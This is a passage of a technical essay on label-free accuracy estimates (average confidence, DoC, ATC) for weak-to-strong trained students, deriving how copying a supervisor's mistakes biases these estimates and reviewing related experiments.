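Suppose two supervisors for a two-class task both give hard labels and are both right 70% of the time. The first makes its mistakes at random, and the student can identify the true class of every input. Among inputs whose true class is 1, 70% have the weak label 1, so the best-fitting student predicts class 1 with confidence 0.7 on those inputs. Likewise, it predicts class 0 with confidence 0.7 when the true class is 0. The student's accuracy is therefore 100%, but its AC is 70%.

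The second supervisor is wrong on every input in one region, such as all the long questions, and right everywhere else. The student can recognise this region, which holds 30% of the inputs, so it can predict every weak label. Its confidence is therefore close to 1 on all inputs, and AC is close to 100%, but the student is right on only 70% of them.

A third supervisor combines the two. It mislabels every input in a recognisable region containing 15% of the inputs, and makes the same number of mistakes at random on the rest.

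| Supervisor's mistakes | r | AC | Student accuracy | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 70% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Half random, half in a region | 0.5 | 85% | 85% | 0.30 |
| All in a region | 1 | 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

AC is exact for the student of the third supervisor, but only because two errors cancel. The student's confidence is 1 inside the region, where it is always wrong, and about 0.82 outside it, where it is always right.

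Burns and colleagues built supervisors of all three kinds to see how the structure of the mistakes affects accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized language model's internal features, using SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each supervisor used only the first k features, and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and the students on hard weak labels for another 13,000.

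The students improved little on these supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement stayed below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to the limited data and a mild penalty on large weights. When they replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, some flipped at random to give the same overall accuracy, the students were much more accurate than their labels. In the mixed case, they added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The students ended up about as accurate as the original labels, having filtered out the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones.

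These experiments measured accuracy and agreement but not AC. The derivation predicts that AC would be too high for the first group of students and too low for the second.

Burns and colleagues ran a larger version on their language tasks, again keeping label accuracy fixed and changing only which labels were wrong. In different runs, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest examples, the shortest ones, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. The students' accuracy varied widely between these conditions, so a supervisor's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how many of its mistakes a student will copy.

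When students learned the mistakes also depended on the kind of mistake. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and learned its mistakes later. When the mistakes were on the longest examples, students learned them much sooner. With random mistakes, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. By the bias identity, a rising copied-error rate pushes AC up relative to accuracy, so AC's bias would change during training in the first two cases.

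### How many mistakes real students copy

Under plain training on weak labels, Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement with its supervisor was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. This held for the language tasks, chess and reward modelling, at every model size.

If agreement A is higher than the supervisor's accuracy a, the student must be copying some mistakes, because matching every correct label would only bring agreement up to a. The fraction of mistakes it copies, r, is at least (A − a)/(1 − a). If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and agreement is 80%, the student copies at least a third of the mistakes. The sign of AC's error depends on whether r is above one half, so this bound doesn't settle it. With this supervisor, agreement would have to exceed 85% to guarantee that r is above one half.

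Comparing agreement with the student's own accuracy is more informative, because in a two-class task agreement A exceeds accuracy s exactly when the copied-error rate r exceeds one half. Burns and colleagues mention a few cases in which agreement fell below the student's accuracy, all of them with the auxiliary confidence loss. This suggests that under plain training agreement was usually higher than accuracy, so an AC equal to agreement would usually have been too high. This is an inference from how they describe the exceptions, so it is weaker evidence than a reported copied-error rate.

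Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students with the same supervisor. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because larger students had more capacity to fit the weak labels and were trained to do so. The trend was strongest on examples the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. Researchers had noticed a similar difficulty in earlier work on distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs.

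If AC equals agreement with the weak labels, it would fall as students get larger and copy fewer of the labels' mistakes, even as their accuracy improves. A developer using AC to compare students of different sizes would then rank the less accurate ones higher.

Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not extend to the situation their experiment represents. A future model trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. It might then copy most of its human supervisors' errors with high confidence, as the second supervisor's student does in the example above, and AC would greatly overstate its accuracy.

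### Soft labels and calibrated supervisors

With soft labels, the student minimises the loss by predicting the average of the supervisor's probabilities over the inputs that the student can't tell apart, rather than how often the supervisor chooses each class.

Take the supervisor with random mistakes again, and suppose that it always has a confidence of 0.7. It is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. On 70% of inputs it gives the true class a probability of 0.7, and on the other 30% it gives the true class 0.3. The student can identify the true class but can't predict the mistakes, so it learns the average:

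0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The student is always right, but its confidence is only 0.58, so AC underestimates its accuracy by 42 points, compared with 30 points for hard labels. AC is also 12 points below agreement, which is still 70%, so AC = A holds only for hard labels.

This example also shows why a calibrated supervisor doesn't guarantee a calibrated student. The student is right on different inputs from the supervisor and averages the supervisor's probabilities, so its confidence no longer matches its accuracy. A student that copied the supervisor's probabilities on every input would stay calibrated, because it would have the same answers and confidences. With the second supervisor, whose mistakes fill a recognisable region, the student's AC and accuracy would both be 70% if the confidence were a constant 0.7.

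A more general result follows from the averaging. When probabilities are averaged, the highest of the averages can't exceed the average of the highest ones. A student that fits soft labels as well as possible therefore has a mean confidence no higher than its supervisor's. If the supervisor is calibrated, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so

AC ≤ a.

Such a student can be more accurate than its supervisor, but its AC will never exceed the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student 79%, AC is at least 9 points too low. With hard labels, the same student's AC could be 84% or 91%, as in the table above. The choice between hard and soft labels can therefore determine whether AC is too high or too low, even if the student's answers are identical.

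Burns and colleagues used soft labels for both reward modelling and the language tasks, and they describe their weak labels as "typically well-calibrated". They noticed this while testing whether students did better when trained only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The good calibration suggests that the inequality is relevant to these tasks. A student that fitted the weak labels ideally would have an AC no higher than its supervisor's accuracy, even if it had closed half the gap to the ceiling.

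This differs from the earlier inference that AC would usually be too high because that inference was about students fitted to hard labels. A developer can partly check which description fits their student by comparing the mean confidences of the student and supervisor on the same inputs, which doesn't require correct labels. If the student's mean confidence is clearly higher, the student has not minimized the soft-label loss.

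### A bound on the student's calibration error

The calibration limit of Yao and colleagues is a theorem based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. Write d for the divergence between the supervisor's and the student's probabilities, averaged over inputs. In terms of ECE for two classes, the theorem is

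|student ECE − supervisor ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d)).

If the divergence between supervisor and student is 0.1, the student's ECE can differ from the supervisor's by up to about 0.31. The divergence is about 0.1 when, for example, the supervisor gives a class a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.48. If the supervisor's ECE is 0.05, the student's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.36. AC's error is at most the ECE, so AC could be off by up to 36 points, and a guarantee that loose would be of little use for judging a student.

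The bound is loose, and the soft-label example with random mistakes is also a counterexample to it as stated. The supervisor's confidence is always 0.7 and the student's is always 0.58, so the average divergence is about 0.07. The bound then allows the ECE to change by at most 0.26, but it changes from 0 to 0.42.

The cause is that the proof substitutes a stricter measure for ECE. ECE compares a model's probability with the share correct among all inputs to which the model gives that probability, while the proof compares it with the true probability for each input. By the proof's measure, the supervisor in the example is not close to the truth. The true class has probability 1 on every input, and the supervisor gives it 0.7 on 70% of inputs and 0.3 on the rest, so its average distance from the truth is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, the same as the student's.

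The theorem holds for the stricter measure, which doesn't change here, but not for ECE in general. A low supervisor ECE and a small divergence therefore don't guarantee a low student ECE, even within the formula's wide limits. If the divergence is exactly zero, the two models give the same probabilities, so a low supervisor ECE does guarantee a low student ECE.

### Measurements with GPT-2 and Pythia

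The experiments that accompany the theorem are more useful because they measured ECE directly. Yao and colleagues used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, the largest Pythia with about a billion parameters. They divided the harmlessness dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples, one for finetuning models on correct labels, one for training students on the supervisors' soft labels, and one for testing.

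More capable students tended to have a larger ECE. For a given student, the ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor got larger. Yao and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off. A larger supervisor produces probabilities closer to the student's, which should lower the ECE, but larger models may be less well calibrated, and the student can inherit their miscalibration. In the Pythia family, the smallest model had the lowest accuracy and the best calibration.

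The larger ECE of stronger students is compatible with the derivation for soft labels. A student that avoids more of its supervisor's mistakes becomes more accurate without becoming more confident, so its ECE can grow. But overconfidence would also increase ECE, which measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction. Large networks are often overconfident even when their training labels are correct, so the ECE values don't show whether AC would have been too high or too low.

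The soft-label derivation also fits the longer-training experiment. Accuracy and ECE both fell towards the supervisor's values, as the derivation predicts for a student that increasingly copies a well-calibrated supervisor.

GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its supervisor, so it was not an exact copy and still disagreed with the supervisor on some test examples. The task has two classes, so exactly one of the two models was right on each of those examples, and the student was wrong on most of them.

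### Why trained students depart from the derivation

The derivations describe a student at the minimum of the loss, but that minimum depends on how much the student can learn. Because a supervisor is a fixed function of the input, a student with unlimited data and enough capacity could predict all of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes that looked random at first. As Burns and colleagues point out, naive fitting to infinite data should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. With hard labels, AC would then be 100% and the student's accuracy would equal the supervisor's.

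Real students train on a limited number of examples, usually briefly. Burns and colleagues used two epochs for the language tasks and one for reward modelling. A student that stops early may not have learned which inputs the supervisor gets wrong, or may not have raised its confidence to match its agreement with the supervisor. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on held-out weak labels. This accuracy doesn't depend on confidence, so two checkpoints with the same answers would score equally even if one had a mean confidence of 0.6 and the other 0.9.

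Training for too long can also make a student overconfident about how often it agrees with its supervisor. A network that has memorised its training labels can keep reducing the training loss by becoming more certain of them, and this extra confidence can carry over to new inputs, where it agrees with the supervisor less often. Olmin and Lindsten assume that a model first moves towards the probabilities that minimise the expected loss, then moves away from them as it overfits. They use this assumption to explain why early stopping works, but do not analyse the training process itself.

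*ProSelfLC* (2022) measured both phases in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 with random label errors. Before the networks began to fit the wrong labels, their accuracy was much higher than their confidence on both training and test data. By the end of training, they were overconfident on the wrongly labelled training examples and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy on test data had become small, but the networks generalised poorly. AC would therefore have been least accurate while the networks were still ignoring the wrong labels, as we would expect from the two-supervisor example.

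An experiment by Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, allows a rough numerical check of the claim that AC measures agreement. They finetuned a text classifier of about 395 million parameters that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones and tested the model on 1,065 examples whose labels they had not changed.

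The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how often the model's answers would match test labels with the same share of random errors as the training labels. The lower figure assumes that a wrong answer never matches a wrong label, and the upper figure assumes that it always does, as it would if every question had two options.

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calculated agreement with noisy labels |
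|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 82.1% | 78–79% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 67–70% |
| 40% | 78.2% | 53.9% | 47–56% |

Mean confidence follows the calculated agreement much more closely than accuracy. With 40% of the labels replaced, AC would underestimate accuracy by 24.3 points, but it is within the calculated range for agreement. In the other rows, it is slightly above agreement, which suggests that some ordinary overconfidence remained.

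This check is limited because each noisy result comes from a single run and the label errors were artificial. Khan and Misri also used a calibration-aware loss and adjusted the model's temperature on a held-out part of the training data, which had the same share of wrong labels. That adjustment would by itself tend to bring confidence closer to the model's rate of agreement with the noisy labels.

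They also tried mistakes that are easier to learn, replacing 20% of the labels with the wrong option ranked most plausible by models trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell further than with random errors, to 79.5%, but mean confidence was only 7.2 points below accuracy, compared with 12.3 points for random errors at the same rate. The bias identity predicts a smaller gap if the model copied more of the mistakes.

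For a student that is not perfectly calibrated to hard weak labels, the error of AC has two parts:

AC − s = (AC − A) + (A − s).

The first part is the student's overconfidence relative to the weak labels. A developer can measure it without correct labels, because the supervisor can label as many new examples as needed. For two classes, the second part equals (1 − a)(2r − 1), where a is the supervisor's accuracy and r is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student copies. The second part is positive if the student copies more than half of those mistakes and negative if it copies less than half, but a developer cannot tell which is true from weak labels alone. In the experiment with 20% random errors, the first part was between 1 and 4 points, and the second was between −13 and −17 points.

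## Which labels set the threshold and the baseline accuracy

DoC and ATC both start from the student's accuracy on a source set. DoC adjusts that accuracy for the change in mean confidence, and ATC uses it to set the threshold. Measuring this accuracy requires correct labels, but weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where these are scarce or don't exist. A developer may have only the supervisor's labels, a few trusted labels from the target distribution, or trusted labels for just the easy examples. Garg and colleagues tested the estimators with correct source labels, so the estimators' behaviour with weak labels has to be derived.

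### Labels from the supervisor

If the supervisor labels the source set, the developer measures how often the student agrees with the supervisor. ATC then sets its threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals this agreement rate. If the target set comes from the same distribution, the share of target examples above the threshold also equals the agreement rate, apart from sampling error. DoC gives the same estimate, because mean confidence is the same on both sets.

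In the earlier example with ten predictions, the student got eight source answers right. If the weak labels match nine of its answers, the threshold drops to between .55 and .62. Eight target confidences are then above it instead of six, so the ATC estimate rises from 60% to 80%. The DoC estimate rises from 72.3% to 82.3%. AC stays at 74.8% because it uses no labels.

DoC rises by the amount by which the weak labels overstate source accuracy. With two classes, weak labels therefore raise DoC if the student copies more than half of the supervisor's mistakes on the source set and lower it if the student copies fewer. The effect on ATC also depends on how many target confidences lie near the threshold. In the example, ATC moved twice as far as DoC because two target confidences (.64 and .60) lie between the old and new thresholds, but only one source confidence (.62) does.

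With weak source labels, DoC can remove the student's overconfidence relative to the supervisor's labels. A student already calibrated to hard weak labels has no such overconfidence, so DoC equals AC. In either case, the developer can have the supervisor label the target set and measure directly how often the student agrees with those labels.

### A few trusted labels from the target distribution

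Suppose instead that experts check 100 examples drawn at random from the target distribution, and the student is right on 80 of them. That 80% is already an unbiased estimate of target accuracy. Mean confidence and the share of examples above any threshold differ only by chance between the checked examples and the target set, so DoC and ATC also return about 80%.

The standard error of that estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Reducing that margin to the 1.5 points in the earlier checkpoint example would take about 2,700 labels.

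If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, chance differences between the sets can make DoC and ATC slightly more accurate than the labelled sample alone. Methods for combining labelled and unlabelled data exploit this effect. Chance differences can also make the estimates worse. For example, if confidence is unrelated to correctness, ATC's standard error with 100 labels is about 5.7 points, compared with 4 for the labelled sample alone.

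In the original weak-to-strong experiment, a developer could have obtained such a sample by holding back some of the supervisor's correctly labelled training examples. In the situation the experiment represents, people may be unable to label a random sample reliably because some of the questions would be too hard for them.

### Trusted labels on easy examples only

People can check easy examples more reliably than hard ones, so a developer is most likely to have trusted labels for the easy ones. Burns and colleagues describe a natural type of systematic error in weak labels, in which the supervisor does well on easy examples and poorly on hard ones. The mistakes that a student might copy from such a supervisor are mostly on examples for which the developer has no trusted labels.

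DoC and ATC now have to correct for a real difference between source and target. DoC is accurate only if the student's average overconfidence is the same on easy and hard examples, and ATC only if, on the hard examples too, as many correct predictions fall below its threshold as wrong predictions fall above it. Good calibration on the easy examples guarantees neither condition.

In a hypothetical two-class task, the supervisor is right on every easy example and on 60% of the hard ones. Two students are calibrated to the supervisor's hard labels on both the easy and the hard examples. On the easy examples, each student is right 95% of the time and has a mean confidence of 95%. On the hard examples, each student matches 90% of the supervisor's correct answers, but the two copy different proportions of its mistakes.

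| Supervisor's mistakes copied | Accuracy on hard examples | Mean confidence on hard examples | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| 20% | 86% | 62% | 62% |

DoC's accuracy estimate is 24 points higher for the less accurate student. The problem can't be detected with the trusted labels, because the supervisor made no mistakes on the easy examples, so neither student had any to copy there. ATC's estimate for the less accurate student would also be too high if most of the copied mistakes scored above its threshold.

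A simple formula covers mixtures of easy and hard examples. Suppose the student's calibration gap on hard examples is the same in both sets, and likewise for easy examples. Then

error of DoC = (target share hard − source share hard) × (gap on hard − gap on easy).

For the student that copies 80% of the mistakes, the accuracy estimate is off by 24 points if all the target examples are hard and by 12 points if half are. The error is zero if the source set has the same share of hard examples as the target set, but the developer would need trusted labels for those examples.

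### Learning from easy examples

In separate experiments, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy examples with correct labels. The results show how far accuracy might fall from an easy source set to a hard target set, but not whether confidence falls with it.

Each chess puzzle had an Elo rating based on human players' successes and failures on it. The researchers finetuned models on puzzles rated below various cutoffs between 800 and 1300, then tested them on all puzzles and on those rated 2000 or above. Finetuning improved performance on the full set, but performance on the hard puzzles stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Training on easy puzzles often also helped on puzzles rated 1500 or higher.

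For the language tasks, an example's difficulty was the size of the smallest model for which that model and every larger one answered correctly. With the number of training examples fixed, accuracy generally rose as the difficulty cutoff was raised, though small models got worse once the examples exceeded their capacity. Large models trained on easy examples often did well. In another test, GPT-4 judged which of two questions was easier, and models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalised well. But the ratings were noisy, so some of the "easy" training questions may have been hard.

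A larger study is more pessimistic. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In their version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

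1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

One study divided each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, finetuned seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others. Gains were largest on bins of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before finetuning. This happened both from easy to hard bins and from hard to easy.

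Kordi and colleagues contrast this with 2024 work by Hase and colleagues, which found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the finer bins and model-based difficulty. The small training sets may also have limited the gains, since a tenth of the ARC science benchmark is only 117 questions.

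Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models. The strongest correlation, 0.56, was with answer length on the MATH benchmark, and some correlations were negative. A source set that is easy for people may therefore include questions that are hard for the student. This could help DoC and ATC, because the developer would see how confident the student is on hard questions. But if the supervisor's mistakes are mainly on questions that people can't answer, the source set would still contain few of those mistakes.

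### Accuracy estimates for unfamiliar groups

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on BREEDS, a group of four image datasets in which each class contains several narrower categories. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise dogs from some breeds and then be tested on others. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. In each pair, the first error is for target images from the categories used in training, and the second is for target images from new categories. Both kinds of target set also include other changes, such as added blur or noise.

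| Dataset | AC | DoC | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 10.88 → 21.64 | 10.47 → 21.22 | 3.88 → 10.28 | 4.19 → 6.63 |
| ENTITY-30 | 14.30 → 26.27 | 13.46 → 25.42 | 7.75 → 14.30 | 7.64 → 10.57 |
| LIVING-17 | 10.46 → 26.11 | 10.14 → 25.73 | 3.95 → 14.49 | 4.21 → 11.39 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.14 → 29.87 | 15.58 → 29.31 | 10.24 → 20.12 | 10.26 → 18.26 |

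The errors of AC and DoC roughly double or more on new categories. ATC remains the most accurate method, but its error reaches 18.26 points on Nonliving-26 even with the better score. Negative entropy has a clear advantage on the new categories, but that advantage would disappear in a two-class task.

Labels from other shifts helped only partly. Garg and colleagues used labelled target sets from the familiar categories to fit a regression that corrected DoC. This reduced DoC's error on the new categories of LIVING-17 from 24.41 to 13.26 points, but ATC had an error of 10.22 without any correction. Similarly, a DoC correction fitted on several levels of easy examples might be too small for hard ones.

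BREEDS is an imperfect substitute for an easy-to-hard test. Its new categories aren't necessarily harder for people to label, and the classifiers were trained on correct labels, so the tests don't cover students that copy their supervisor's mistakes. A student has also seen much more varied data in pretraining than these classifiers, although pretraining made no difference to ATC's effectiveness in a check on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

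When a shift mainly changes the proportion of hard examples, a developer can estimate accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of easy images and 60% of hard ones, and 90% of the source images are easy. Its source accuracy is 91.5%. If 40% of the target images are easy, its estimated target accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%.

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, used 40 levels of difficulty. They trained several networks, averaged their predicted probabilities for each image and calculated the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. An image's difficulty score is this entropy averaged over training. On three alternative versions of CIFAR-10, most of the loss of accuracy came from images with high scores,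 and reweighting the source accuracies by difficulty gave good estimates of accuracy on some of the datasets.

The method assumes that images with the same score are equally easy to classify in the source and target sets. Şimşek and colleagues point out that it misses errors that the networks agree on, such as classifying planes over the sea as ships. Several students trained on the same weak labels could likewise agree on the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which would make those examples look easy. Reweighting also needs labelled source examples at every level of difficulty in the target set, because it uses them to estimate accuracy at each level.

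This limitation applies even under covariate shift, which is how Burns and colleagues classify easy-to-hard generalisation. Garg and colleagues' guarantee for covariate shift requires every kind of target input to occur in the source data. If the source examples are all easy, the developer has to assume something about how the student behaves on hard ones.

### Weak-to-strong training on shifted data

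In the usual tests of DoC and ATC, the classifier is trained on source data and then applied to target data. A weak-to-strong student may instead be trained on weakly labeled examples that resemble the target, while the developer's trusted labels, which form the source set, can come from the supervisor's training data. The student may therefore be confident on the target set because it has learned the supervisor's mistakes there, and the source set would not show this overconfidence.

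In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on correctly labeled data from one distribution, then used them to label data from another distribution for the students. When the supervisors were trained on ImageNet photographs, the student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

The table shows accuracies for plain weak-to-strong training. The ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels for the new data.

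| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.90% | 66.83% | 74.49% |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 43.83% | 46.82% | 94.76% |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 66.90% | 67.83% | 97.93% |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.18% | 25.68% | 59.72% |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers (Llama models) | 68.17% | 68.60% | 72.15% |
| Medical exams, India to the US (70-billion-parameter student) | 25.70% | 27.57% | 36.37% |

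The text results varied more than the image results. For example, a student with 14 billion parameters recovered about half the gap on the Amazon reviews.

The tissue-image task has two classes, so the formulas for copied mistakes apply. If the student shared 95% of its supervisor's correct answers, it must have copied about 87% of the supervisor's mistakes to reach an accuracy of 67.83%. It would then agree with the supervisor about 92% of the time. If it were calibrated to the supervisor's hard labels, its AC would be almost 25 points too high. The 95% is an assumption, but the student must have copied more than half of the mistakes unless it rejected at least 23% of the supervisor's correct answers.

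Jeon and colleagues also found that supervisors trained from different random starting points varied much more in accuracy on shifted data than on familiar data. A supervisor's accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its labels on shifted data. In RAVEN, their proposed training method, the student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The student usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight, without using correct labels. With three supervisors, RAVEN raised accuracy on the wildlife photographs to 52.79%, still far below the ceiling.

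Shifts in the mix of groups can cause similar failures. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse a regression problem with a majority group and a minority group, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Given enough weak labels, the student outperforms its supervisor when the minority share is the same in the supervisor's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data. If the shares differ, the student can fail to outperform its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

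The formula for DoC's error also applies to these groups, with "minority" in place of "hard". Suppose a student is overconfident by 2 points on the majority and 30 points on the minority. If the minority share rises from 10% in the source set to 40% in the target set, DoC's accuracy estimate is 0.3 × 28 = 8.4 points too high.

When the shares differ, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. This consistently improved accuracy across several image benchmarks and ten pairs of models. But the method depends on those confident answers being mostly right, and a student that has confidently copied its supervisor's mistakes could train on them again.

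## How the auxiliary confidence loss changes each estimate

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues trains a student partly on the weak labels and partly on its own current answers, which the loss treats as certain. This is similar to retraining a student on its most confident answers, except that it happens at every step of finetuning. The loss made many students more accurate, but it also raises their confidence by an amount that depends on a weight the developer picks. This increase affects the AC, DoC and ATC estimates very differently.

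### The loss function

In a two-class task, let f be the probability that the student gives to class 1 and q the probability that the weak label gives to it. The loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(q, f) + α × CE(h, f),

where CE(y, f) = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f) is the cross-entropy between a target y and the student's prediction. The target h is the student's own prediction after hardening, which means that h is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

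Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the same loss can be written with a single blended target:

L = CE((1 − α)q + αh, f).

Suppose the weak label gives class 1 a probability of 0.4, but the student predicts class 1. With α = 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 = 0.85, so the target for class 1 moves from slightly below 0.5 to well above it.

Burns and colleagues used α = 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, increasing α linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training. They set t for each batch so that exactly half the examples were above it. With their batches of 32, the 16 examples with the highest f got h = 1. This assumes that the two classes are equally common, which was roughly true because they had balanced the datasets. The balancing made little difference for most pairs of models but helped a lot in a few settings. They consider it practical only for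 tasks with few classes.

### Gains in accuracy

The loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. If the supervisor were right 70% of the time and the ceiling model 85%, that increase would raise the student's accuracy from about 74% to 82%. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly all of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

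For smaller students, the loss worked slightly worse than plain training. It also had little effect or did harm on some datasets where larger models performed worse even with correct labels. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so tuning alone doesn't explain the result for the largest student. But they checked their methods against correct labels many times, which a developer without such labels couldn't do.

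Students trained with the loss agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. They also overfitted less. For wide gaps, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training gained about 15 points of PGR under plain training but only about 5 with the loss. In the example above, 5 points of PGR is 0.75 points of accuracy, so an estimate used to choose a checkpoint would have to be more precise than under plain training.

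*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) connects the drop in agreement with the gain in accuracy. Its theory covers regression, where the student's improvement is at least roughly the size of its disagreement with the supervisor, and it cites the agreement results of Burns and colleagues as evidence that something similar holds for classification. For two classes, the exact relationship follows from the earlier formulas. If the supervisor has accuracy a and the student shares a fraction c of its correct answers, then

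student accuracy − a = disagreement − 2a(1 − c).

Disagreement with the supervisor raises accuracy by its full amount only if the student keeps all of the supervisor's correct answers. If a student disagrees with a 70% accurate supervisor on 16% of inputs and rejects 5% of the supervisor's correct answers, it loses 3.5 points on those answers and gains 12.5 points on the other disagreements, for a net gain of 9 points. If all of the disagreement fell on correct answers, accuracy would drop by 16 points.

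Reinforcing the student's own answers can also make it learn less of what the supervisor is meant to teach. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a rough substitute for the loss on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public. Each training question appeared twice, once with the weak supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. This improved accuracy, but the model picked up less of the style the training was meant to transfer.

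### Why the student's earlier leaning decides

The next few steps derive where the loss leads in the ideal case. Take a group of inputs that the student can't tell apart, and let q be the average probability that the weak labels give to class 1 in this group. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so training moves the student towards

f = (1 − α)q + α × 1[f > t],

where 1[f > t] is 1 if f is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side has two possible values, (1 − α)q + α and (1 − α)q. A value is stable if it lies on the side of the threshold that produced it.

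With t = 0.5 and α of at least 0.5, both values are stable for every q between 0 and 1. The upper one is above 0.5 because it is larger than α, and the lower one is below 0.5 because it is smaller than 1 − α. Suppose α = 0.75 and the weak labels give class 1 an average probability of 0.3. A student that starts at f = 0.6 moves to 0.825 and stays there. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.075, which is a confidence of 0.925 in class 0. The weak labels are the same in both cases, so the student's starting prediction determines which class it ends up predicting.

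The loss is lower at the answer the weak labels favour (0.27 compared with 0.46 in this example). But gradient descent follows only the local slope, so from either side of 0.5 it moves towards the stable value on that side.

With a smaller α, the weak labels can still overturn a student's leaning. At α = 0.25, both answers are stable only if q is between one third and two thirds. This suggests that the weak labels can correct the student for a while during the warm-up, after which its remaining leanings become self-sustaining. For q = 0.3, a leaning towards class 1 becomes stable once α passes 0.29, which happens less than 8% of the way through training if α is rising to 0.75.

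Burns and colleagues wanted the loss to favour what the pretrained student already knows, and the gains in accuracy suggest that its leanings are often right. But the loss raises confidence in right and wrong leanings alike. If c is now the weak labels' average support for the class that the student predicts, both stable values give

confidence = α + (1 − α)c.

With α = 0.75, confidence never falls below 75%, even where nearly every weak label contradicts the student.

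The batch threshold makes this formula an approximation. If the student assigns 18 of the 32 examples in a batch to class 1, the two of those with the lowest f get h = 0, contrary to the student's answer. For random batches from balanced data, the split is exactly even only 14% of the time, and an average of about two examples per batch are reassigned this way, always the least confident predictions of the class overrepresented in the batch. The true confidences of weakly supported answers would therefore tend to be somewhat lower than the formula gives, and some of those answers may flip.

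### Effect on the ten predictions

The earlier example with ten source and ten target predictions shows how the estimates change. We assume that the original confidences are the weak labels' support for each predicted class, and that the loss with α = 0.75 changes the confidences but none of the answers. A confidence of 0.52 then rises to 0.88, and one of 0.98 rises to 0.995.

| Estimate | Plain training | With the loss |
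|---|---|---|
| AC | 74.8% | 93.7% |
| DoC | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| ATC, threshold refitted | 60% | 60% |
| ATC, old threshold kept | 60% | 100% |

AC rises by almost 19 points because the mean target confidence is now 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.748 = 0.937. If the student got seven of the ten target answers right, AC's error grows from 4.8 points to 23.7.

DoC changes less, because the source confidences rise too. Mean confidence is 0.956 on the source set and 0.937 on the target set, so the fall is 1.9 points instead of 7.7. The general formula is

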